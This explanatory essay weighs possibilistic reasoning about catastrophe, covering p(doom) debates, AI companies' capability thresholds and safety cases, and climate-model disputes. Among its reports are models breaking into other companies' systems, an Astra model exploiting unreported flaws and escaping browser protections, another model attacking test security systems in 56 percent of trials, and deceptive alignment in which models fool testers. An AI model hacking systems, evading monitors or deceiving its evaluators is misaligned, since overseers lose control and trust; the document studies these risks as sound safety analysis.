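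Coxon and Hubinger made opposite decisions about working at Anthropic, although both regard the danger as grave. According to Coxon, people at the company think they have to build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. He considers that a gamble no private company should take. Coxon and Hubinger disagree about whether Anthropic's work makes a catastrophe less likely, which a p(doom) doesn't measure.

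The most ambitious political proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could dissolve companies that did. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) says that Sanders introduced the bill on September 3, while the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says that the two men unveiled it almost three weeks later. The earlier date is probably right, since Axios already mentioned the proposal in the week Coxon resigned. Sanders's support for a ban therefore didn't depend on Hubinger's 10 percent estimate.

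His office justified the bill with recent incidents. Models that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic and Meta had admitted to similar break-ins by their own models. Such incidents are relevant to likelihood because each failure of control makes the next one more credible, though hacking a company is far less serious than exterminating humanity. The bill itself depends on capabilities. According to the Los Angeles Times, it defines superintelligence partly as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would end once the rules are in place, but the ban would remain indefinitely, even if researchers later found such systems to be safe.

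Two employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill gave different reasons. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", which is an argument from possibility. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. If new evidence lowered the risk to 1 percent, Scholz would lose his reason for supporting the ban, but Cerón Uribe would still have his.

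Sanders returned to the subject in early December, in a speech declaring AI a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that perhaps all the experts' fears are misplaced, but "I would rather be safe than sorry". He spoke of a "real possibility" that AI could escape human control. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that AI's creators see a "significant chance" that it will eliminate our species.

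A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up a great deal if the technology turned out to be safe, so "better safe than sorry" is harder to justify for a ban than for a smoke alarm, which costs little. Sanders himself says that AI could benefit humanity under proper controls. He compared AI companies to a toy maker whose product injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers ill, but in those cases the authorities act on harm that has already happened. His speech comes closer than anything else in this debate to a possibilistic license, but it isn't a clear case because he relies on experts who think the danger is considerable. He might drop the ban if they changed their minds, though he hasn't said how low the risk would have to be.

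Other politicians didn't take up the number either. Asked about the controversy, a British government spokesperson told CBS News that the country would keep testing advanced models and base its policy on evidence. President Trump continued to resist more federal oversight after Hubinger published his figure. Sanders had already wanted a ban before then.

### Opposite policies from the same danger

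If people can use a stated danger to justify whatever they already wanted, we should find them citing the same danger in support of incompatible policies. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, claims that warnings about superintelligence mainly help the companies that issue them. Presenting superintelligence as both inevitable and deadly makes these companies look indispensable as its guardians, which helps them raise money and escape democratic control. Each company can also justify going faster by pointing to a rival that might be less careful.

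O'Sullivan explains well how a warning can serve the person who gives it, but he offers little evidence of what company leaders privately believe. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, also suspected that some of the messages in September might be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt. A warning that is good for business can still be sincere, and it can be true even if the speaker is acting out of self-interest. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) similarly traces speculation about AI to science fiction, quasi-religious hopes and the interests of technology companies. We can't judge the size of the risk from any of these motives or influences.

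Opponents of AI regulation, like its supporters, sometimes argue without considering probability. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts, each from a different camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, writes that a misaligned superintelligence will be motivated to wipe out humanity and wants governments to halt or strictly control development. The investor Marc Andreessen writes that technology can solve every material problem and treats regulation as the enemy. Both write as if they were certain. The third text, from the Distributed AI Research Institute, is mainly concerned with the people whom AI already harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps tend to present the future as largely fixed, which leaves governments with fewer options to consider. They read only one text from each camp, so they can't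 show that any government narrowed its options as a result.

Company leaders mostly say that they are uncertain and carry on developing AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have all mentioned probabilities of about 10 to 25 percent while continuing at full speed. This can be consistent, because a leader who thinks that rivals would build the same systems less carefully may believe that stopping would leave the risk unchanged or increase it. But the same argument would justify continuing at 1 percent or at 50, so it doesn't depend on the stated probability.

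On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new advanced models and start training its next one about six weeks late, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He said that the delay was a proactive step and not a response to a particular danger. A six-week delay gives up much less than a permanent ban would, so a wide range of probabilities could justify it. In the essay that announced the delay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei still rejected stopping altogether, because he believes that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The company's course therefore depends, at least in principle, on a judgment about likelihood,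 but he didn't say how doubtful he would have to become.

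## Why do AI companies act on dangers they cannot rule out?

AI companies have written safety rules that depend on what a model can do rather than on how likely a catastrophe is. If a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, the rules require stronger safeguards. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have several times applied those safeguards without confirming that a model had the ability, because their tests could no longer rule it out.

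### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work without people. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

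OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, measurable through tests, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be plausible, which OpenAI takes to mean that one can identify a causal pathway to it. A pathway can exist even if hardly anyone would ever follow it, so this criterion requires the harm to be possible but sets no minimum likelihood.

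OpenAI tests a model after removing most of the model's refusals and giving it the best available tools, since a determined attacker might do the same. It compares the scores with levels it chose beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results, can ask for deeper studies, and makes what the company calls a "holistic judgment". Top management accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

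Nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before the safeguards apply. The group considers likelihood later, when it judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the rules don't set a figure for how small the remaining risk must be.

### Biological weapons: ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4

OpenAI first used its High rating as a precaution in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In the system card, its report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave the rating because earlier models had been close to the threshold and small improvements add up. If a company compares each new model only with the one before, a gain of 5 percent looks harmless, but ten such gains compound to more than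 60 percent.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent answered 4 of 10 very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. But ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a virology test, and it scored below the median expert at correcting laboratory procedures. Seven outside specialists found that it could do days of research in minutes, but that it made mistakes that could set a moderately experienced person back by months. A reasonable reader could place the system just below the threshold or just above it.

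Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that releasing the system without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't be sure of the danger. *Risky Business*, a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

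Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated ASL-3, which combined stronger security against theft of the model with filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but the policy required it to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

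In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, and Anthropic thought this too close to a dangerous level to rule out ASL-3. It did rule out the next level, ASL-4, for the same model, and it ruled out ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day. Anthropic could therefore rule out a level under this standard, which it could not do if the mere possibility of danger were enough to act on.

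### Cyberattacks: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on a model for writing software, gives the clearest account of what "cannot rule out" means. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering serious flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill. A model that fails any of the tests is not High. But the tests are easier than real attacks (for example, nobody is defending the simulated network), so a model that passes all three may or may not be High.

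Passing all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be High. In possibility theory, failing any test makes "High" impossible, and passing all three makes it possible but not necessary. Earlier models had each failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI treated it as High.

The difference between "ruled out" and "not ruled out" can be very small. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which was tested with 34 challenges, each run three times. It succeeded in 87 percent of attempts, and its successor in 90 percent. That is about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but any rule with a sharp threshold will sometimes treat two nearly identical models differently.

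Passing still makes it more likely that a model is High. Suppose that 20 percent of new models are High and always pass, and that a quarter of the others pass too. Out of 100 models, 20 High ones and 20 weaker ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being High. OpenAI published no such estimate, and it may not have needed one. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cause a loss of 1, and releasing a High model without safeguards causes an average loss of 50. Safeguards that prevent the whole loss are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is High is above 2 percent. The chance will usually be above that when a company has lost its main reason for thinking a model harmless.

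I think the best justification for these decisions is that leaving out a needed safeguard would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary one. The company can therefore act sensibly without knowing whether the chance of danger is 10 percent or 80 percent. This justification gets weaker as the safeguards get more expensive.

### Astra

The safeguards for a Critical model are much more burdensome, since they can include stopping work on it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

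On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on experts' assessments and tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it acted as an agent, including in training. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

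OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws, but its training data might have described those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account.

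The precaution proved right in this case, less than four weeks after it began. This is weak evidence about the biological ratings, because a company can safely test a model by letting it attack a browser in a laboratory, but not by letting a novice build a weapon.

However, OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. It paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after a July attack involving other OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then continued with smaller projects under stricter controls, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions. OpenAI's rule required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, so it can argue that it complied. But it applied the full High safeguards when it couldn't rule out High, yet paused only part of the work when it couldn't rule out Critical. This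 could be because it weighed the drawbacks of each precaution, or because it found its own rule inconvenient.

To release Astra, OpenAI had to judge that the remaining risk was small enough. One piece of evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so other protections, such as filters and account monitoring, matter a great deal. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. However, even 100 tests without such an attempt would be compatible with a true rate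 of up to about 3 percent.

### Setting an acceptable probability of harm

Other industries set limits on the risk itself. Aviation regulators, for instance, expect manufacturers to keep the chance of a catastrophic system failure below about one in a billion per flight hour. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss similar limits for AI, called risk thresholds, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). One such threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly probability of a certain harm by more than a fixed amount.

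In an example with invented figures, a regulator sets the limit at 0.01 percentage points a year for an attack that kills thousands. Each person who attempts one has a 1 in a million chance of success without AI and a 1 in 100,000 chance with the model's help. Safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to get that help.

| People who try each year | Added yearly risk without safeguards | Added yearly risk with safeguards |
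|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.018 points | 0.0009 points |
| 200 | 0.18 points | 0.009 points |
| 2,000 | 1.8 points | 0.09 points |

A risk threshold makes the company consider how many people would try, how much the model helps them and how well the safeguards work. It also lets the company compare different dangers and lets outsiders argue about whether 0.01 points is too much. A capability threshold leaves that choice implicit in a phrase such as "meaningful help". But nobody knows how many people would try. The safeguarded model is well within the limit if 20 people try and nine times over it if 2,000 do, so a company that wanted to release the model could choose the lower number.

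Koessler and her coauthors accept that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They also think that regulators have more right than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. I find their recommendation convincing, because someone who sets a capability threshold has already made a rough guess about risk and might as well publish it.

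The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two approaches. Companies that sign it agree to estimate how probable and severe the harms are, to define measurable levels of risk, and to explain why they accept the remaining risk. The code doesn't set a maximum probability, so each company chooses its own criteria.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets this code and a Californian law. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the framework gives neither an estimate nor a limit. Its risk levels still describe what models can do, and the highest level for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold. OpenAI presents its "unable to rule out" decisions as a safety margin, but it cannot say how large the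 margin is, as an engineer can for a bridge designed to hold more weight than it should ever carry.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have used safety cases for decades in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI models, whose developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. "Safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable. Developers don't have to prove that harm is impossible, which is the demand Schneier rightly objected to.

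The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it is too weak to do the harm in question. When a company announces that it can't rule out a dangerous ability, it can no longer make this argument and needs another. OpenAI lists several others: attackers can't get the model to help, monitors will catch them before they do much damage, or only trustworthy people have access. For harm the model might cause by itself, a company can argue that the model reliably follows instructions or lacks the access it would need.

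Reviewers then have to ask whether these protections could fail together. A second safeguard adds little if the same trick defeats both, as with a second check on airline passengers. A good safety case has to address this possibility, which a list of safeguards doesn't reveal.

A safety case is harder to make for a model that might deceive its testers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) works through a basic example with two hazards. One is help with weapons of mass destruction, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the goals its developers intended. Good behavior in tests is weak evidence against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model would behave well in tests too. The developer needs other evidence, for instance about what the model could do if its goals were bad.

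OpenAI's November 18, 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. A safety case would have to show that these layers together make the risk acceptable.

### Is this possibilistic reasoning?

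These decisions only partly meet the test for whether likelihood matters. If terrorists became a hundred times less interested in biological weapons, a model with the same test scores would still be rated High, so the trigger is possibilistic in that respect. But the companies' response changes with evidence about the model, as it did when Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 and when OpenAI judged its earlier models to be below High in cybersecurity.

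The danger is also much narrower than the ones Cheney and Rumsfeld spoke of. Engineers can investigate within weeks whether Astra can break into hardened systems without help, and the response consists mostly of security measures, filters and delays. By contrast, someone who says that AI might destroy humanity has not named a test that could show otherwise, whatever probability he assigns. Rumsfeld's remark about the absence of evidence also has a legitimate use here. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to bring out its abilities, so a poor score is reassuring only to the extent that the test was thorough.

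Precautionary ratings are harder to revise in practice than in principle. OpenAI first applied its precautionary rating for biology to ChatGPT agent, and still applied it to GPT-5.3-Codex seven months later. Since each new model is usually more capable than the last, a company that can't rule out an ability today will rarely be able to rule it out next year, unless it designs better tests.

### Who decides what counts as ruled out?

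The companies write the thresholds, choose the tests and interpret the results. These choices can determine which safeguards a model gets, as the release of GPT-5.3-Codex shows. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. It said the High rating required them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated this ability, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it.

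OpenAI applied two standards to the same model. It assumed the model had the hacking ability because tests couldn't rule it out, but that it lacked long-range autonomy because tests hadn't demonstrated it. The rules give some support to both readings, since the sentence about autonomy appears in the description of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards. If a company can choose between the two standards case by case, it can justify almost any conclusion.

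Critics made a similar complaint after the attack on Hugging Face. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, several argue that the models involved had already met the Critical definition in July. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported this, but noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the attack may not have shown. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly. It wrote in its August announcement that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High.

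The law gives outsiders only limited help. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish safety rules and follow them, or face fines that could run into millions of dollars. But each company writes its own rules and can change them. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it, but OpenAI announced no new version on its *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9.

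Outside experts can reduce the problem if they test the model and publish what they find. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and independent organizations test Astra. But under its 2025 rules, OpenAI decides when a model needs outside testing, and its management makes the final decision about release.

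## When is it justified to act on a possibility without a likelihood?

Climate scientists can't rerun the next hundred years the way a company can retest an AI model when it can't rule out a dangerous ability. Some philosophers of science therefore argue that climate scientists should often state which outcomes are possible without giving probabilities. This is the most careful defense of possibilistic reasoning, and its proponents require much more evidence for a possibility than Cheney or Rumsfeld did.

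### When climate models agree

Climate models are computer simulations of the atmosphere, the oceans and the ice, built by research centers in many countries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the United Nations, bases some of its probabilities on how closely these models agree. Suppose most of them predict about 3 degrees of warming and a few predict 2 or 5. Scientists would fit a curve to these results, which would give values near 3 a high probability and values near 5 a low one.

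The philosophers Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav both criticize this practice. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) writes for people who must choose a policy without reliable probabilities. He borrows Clarke's word "probabilism" for the opposing view that probability is the right way to express every kind of uncertainty.

The most detailed argument is in Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), which concludes that probabilities based on climate models are "unreliable to an unquantifiable extent". The teams that build the models share theories and sometimes computer code, so several models may agree because they contain the same mistake. The models also have known faults, for instance in how they represent clouds. Scientists would need a better tool than the models to find out how much such a fault affects a forecast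 for 2100, but the models are the main tool they have.

Katzav's example is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. A large inflow of fresh water can make it collapse. Models from about 2010 simulated a collapse this century only when scientists added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. This was a fault in the models, and nobody had a well-supported estimate of how it affected the forecasts. Anyone who counted model runs would have given a collapse a very low probability because of this fault rather than because of evidence about the ocean.

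The IPCC knows about the problem, so in its 2013 report it called the range covering 90 percent of model results only "likely", which in its vocabulary means a probability of at least 66 percent. Katzav regards this as an improvement, but it leaves up to a third of the probability outside the range without showing where it lies. A town planning its sea defenses mostly wants to know about the upper end.

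Experts can also be badly wrong about machines they designed. *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (Hansson, 2016) gives the example of an influential 1975 report that predicted one meltdown in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. After about 15,000 reactor years there had been ten, or one in every 1,500. With hundreds of reactors running, people could discover the error by counting accidents. They couldn't check a prediction about the Atlantic this way, because there is only one.

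### Dethier's objections

Corey Dethier, another philosopher of science, thinks the critics go too far. In *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models* (2023), he points out that every scientific model simplifies. Astronomers can calculate how fast the planets move by treating them as points, although this gets their density badly wrong. Climate models from as early as the 1970s predicted quite well how temperature would rise with greenhouse gases. He concludes that we should trust the models for some purposes and not others, deciding case by case.

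Katzav replies that he never objected to simplification as such. He argues that if a model has a specific, serious fault in simulating ocean currents, its success with global temperature is irrelevant to whether it can simulate a change in those currents. He also thinks the problem is general, because natural variability affects nearly every climate forecast and the models have well-known difficulties representing it.

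Dethier's best argument concerns the past. To work out how much of the observed warming is due to greenhouse gases, scientists fit an equation of roughly this form:

observed change = (β₁ × X₁) + (β₂ × X₂) + … + natural variability

Each X is the "fingerprint" of one cause, meaning the pattern of warming and cooling that it would produce at different heights in the atmosphere. Each β is the share of the change due to that cause. If β for greenhouse gases is 0.95, they are responsible for 95 percent of the warming. But the fingerprints usually come from climate models. If the models show only what is possible, it follows only that greenhouse gases may have caused the warming, whereas the IPCC considers the human contribution beyond doubt.

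Katzav doesn't address this argument in his reply. He could say that his claim is about predictions, and that even there he says only that possibilities are "typically" better. Dethier anticipates the first point, noting that scientists also use these studies of the past to forecast future warming, which makes them hard to separate from predictions. The argument seems to bring possibilism close to deciding case by case, since it limits possibilism to cases like the Atlantic circulation, where scientists can identify a particular gap in their knowledge and have reason to think it matters.

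Dethier and Katzav also disagree about extremes. A probability curve has tails, so it gives some information about very high and very low outcomes. Dethier thinks possibilists refuse to say anything about them. His method assumes that the real climate behaves like one more model from the same group. Katzav replies that this assumption is false whenever all the models share a fault.

Katzav adds that a low probability can hide how much we don't know. A supervolcano eruption before 2100 deserves a low probability because such eruptions have been rare. Scientists worry that tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could become unstable and raise sea levels substantially by 2100, but they don't yet know whether this can happen. If both events were given a probability of 1 percent, nobody could tell from the figure that next year's research might completely change the second estimate but probably won't change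 the first.

Dethier accepts that scientists may sometimes do best to give politicians only possibilities. He compares this to rounding, which does little harm at the end of a calculation but can produce a large error if done at every step. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, he argues that a word like "likely" expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method of scoring. If so, an official needs a further reason to treat "likely" as a probability when calculating an expected loss.

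### Which possibilities count?

If everything that nobody has ruled out counts as possible, the list of possibilities is endless. Katzav imagines a six-year-old who suspects that a neighbor his age hacks into his Minecraft world at night, while the computer is offline and switched off. The child can't rule this out, but only because he knows so little about hacking. We shouldn't base plans on that kind of ignorance.

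Betz requires a possibility to be consistent with our background knowledge. He calls a possibility "verified" when researchers have shown that it is consistent, and "falsified" when they have shown that it isn't. Katzav objects that nobody can check a climate forecast against everything we know, so a strict version of this test would halt scientific advice.

Katzav proposes that an outcome is possible if we don't know that it won't happen and it fits knowledge that is at least roughly right about how the system works. This requires showing that something like the existing circumstances and known mechanisms could bring the outcome about. His example is the claim that carbon dioxide emissions will delay the next ice age. In the 1970s and 1980s, the relevant models were too crude to support any specific claim about the delay, but scientists accepted the delay as possible when it appeared in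 models that roughly represented the main parts of the climate system.

An outcome that passes this test is a "full" possibility, which people should take seriously in decisions. A "partial" possibility may deserve research, but it is at best unclear whether anyone should act on it. A full possibility is no more possible when ten models show it than when one does, so agreement between models can't create false confidence.

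This differs from the version of possibility theory that treats a degree of possibility as an upper limit on a probability. Le Cozannet and colleagues used that version in 2017 for sea-level rise by 2100 if emissions stay very high. The IPCC had given the range from 0.52 to 0.98 meters a probability of at least 66 percent, so they gave it a possibility of 1 and gave higher levels a possibility of 0.34 or less. Katzav objects that this treats a rise above 0.98 meters as only partly possible while allowing it a chance of up to 34 percent, which no harbor authority could ignore. This approach also relies on the doubtful IPCC figure that possibilities were supposed to replace.

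Possibilists still want to distinguish near possibilities from remote ones. The 2022 conference abstract *A possibilistic epistemology of climate modeling* recommends asking first whether a model's result is fully possible and then how remote it is. Katzav suggests that a three-term American presidency became a less remote possibility once Donald Trump was in his second term. He admits that the formal theory treats all full possibilities as equal and cannot yet express such differences in remoteness.

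Joe Roussos, a philosopher in Stockholm, suspects that no concept of possibility can fit the evidence from climate models, come in degrees and guide decisions without turning out to be probability. He argued this in a talk, *Possibilities in climate science* (Roussos, 2022). He has a point, because someone who spends more on the less remote of two equally bad outcomes is letting likelihood affect the decision, like the intelligence analyst who judged one plot ten times as likely as another without any statistics. Possibilists could reply that a ranking is safer than a number, because nobody can multiply a ranking by a loss and get a falsely precise result. They would then be objecting mainly to numerical probabilities, and would still be considering likelihood, unlike followers of the one percent doctrine.

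### Choosing a sea wall from a list

Katzav leaves how to decide to others, and mentions a later chapter by Roussos in *Modeling the Possible* (edited by Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025) as sympathetic to the possibilists. An invented example shows why such decisions are difficult. A town can build a sea wall 1, 2 or 5 meters high. If the sea rises above the wall, the town loses 100 on top of the wall's cost.

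| Wall | Cost | Total loss if the sea rises 0.5 m | If it rises 1.5 m | If it rises 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| 2 m | 15 | 15 | 15 | 115 |
| 5 m | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If the town chooses the wall with the smallest worst-case loss, it builds the 5-meter wall, because the worst-case loss is 80, compared with 105 or 115 for the other walls. But if scientists classify a 4-meter rise as only a partial possibility and the town leaves it out, the 2-meter wall has the smallest worst-case loss, 15. Another rule in decision theory averages the best and worst cases. If the town considers all three rises and gives the best and worst cases equal weight, the average losses are 55 for the 1-meter wall, 65 for the 2-meter wall and 80 for the 5-meter wall, so it builds the 1-meter wall.

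So the town could end up with any of the three walls without anyone stating a probability. Betz notes, citing Hansson, that where we draw the line between possible and impossible affects such a decision as much as the rule we choose. Whoever draws that line has a lot of power, as OpenAI does when it decides what its tests have ruled out.

A plan the town can add to later may be better. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes robust decision-making, a method that tests each plan against many plausible futures. The town might find that a 2-meter wall on stronger foundations costs 20, and that adding 3 meters later would cost another 65. Its total loss is then 20 if the sea rises 0.5 or 1.5 meters, and 85 if it rises 4 meters and the town reacts in time. This plan is nearly as safe as building the tallest wall now, and its initial cost is a quarter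 as much.

One can also use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. *Environmental decision-making under uncertainty* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2022) applies this "confidence approach" to hurricane insurance, where different models give different answers. When more is at stake, an insurer needs more confidence, so it has to consider a wider range of probabilities.

### Hansson's two tests

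Suppose somebody argues that we should not take an action because it could lead to a disaster. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, an essay on nanotechnology, calls this a "mere possibility argument". He thinks such arguments are sometimes reasonable. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, points it at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it is sensible to warn him that the gun could be loaded, even if we have no reason to think it is. The visitor gives up nothing by putting it down.

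Stopping research on tiny devices that carry medicine to a diseased organ is harder to justify. The devices might prove toxic years later, but they might also cure people whom doctors can't cure now. We could also make the same kind of argument against almost anything, including doing nothing, because it could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The first, the test of alternative effects, is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Critics of nanotechnology feared that armies would use insect-sized flying robots as weapons. But governments could also use the robots to spy on each other, which might prevent a war if reliable intelligence makes war less likely. The second, the test of alternative causes, is whether the harm is just as plausible without the action. Some people opposed nanotechnology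 because it would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Nearly every useful technology could do that, including any that received nanotechnology's funding instead, so it is not a reason to stop nanotechnology in particular.

According to a footnote in Hansson's essay, an opposite possibility can defeat an argument from a bare possibility even if nobody can tell which of the two is more plausible. This makes such arguments very easy to defeat, because a critic only needs another bare possibility whose effect matters as much. If the two effects matter equally, though, the critic has shown only that the original argument fails, not that we should go ahead.

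Betz rightly considers such symmetry arguments weak and preliminary, since better information will make them obsolete. But this also makes them useful, because anyone who wants to defend a warning against the tests has to explain why the disaster is better supported than its opposite, and the argument then no longer rests on mere possibility.

### Precautions that forbid themselves

Under the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain in some form, governments should act against serious threats before they have scientific proof. The philosopher Neil Manson showed in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that each of its many versions specifies how bad the damage has to be, how strong the evidence for it has to be, and what the government should then do. In the most extreme version, the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a ban.

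Manson objected that this version defeats itself. Suppose it requires a treaty that cuts carbon emissions sharply. The treaty could cause an economic depression, which could bring down governments, and the resulting chaos could end in nuclear war. This is far-fetched but possible, so the principle that requires the treaty also forbids it.

Cass Sunstein, who coined the term "probability neglect", made a similar argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005) with more ordinary examples. Strict rules for new medicines protect patients from harmful drugs but also delay drugs that would save lives. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein argued that if every serious risk requires precaution, the precautionary principle forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. He thought people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others.

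Defenders of precaution can answer by stating when it applies. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on John Rawls's theory of justice to set out three conditions under which it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable possible outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, which would exclude Manson's story about the treaty. Sunstein was also willing to accept precaution against catastrophes under suitable conditions.

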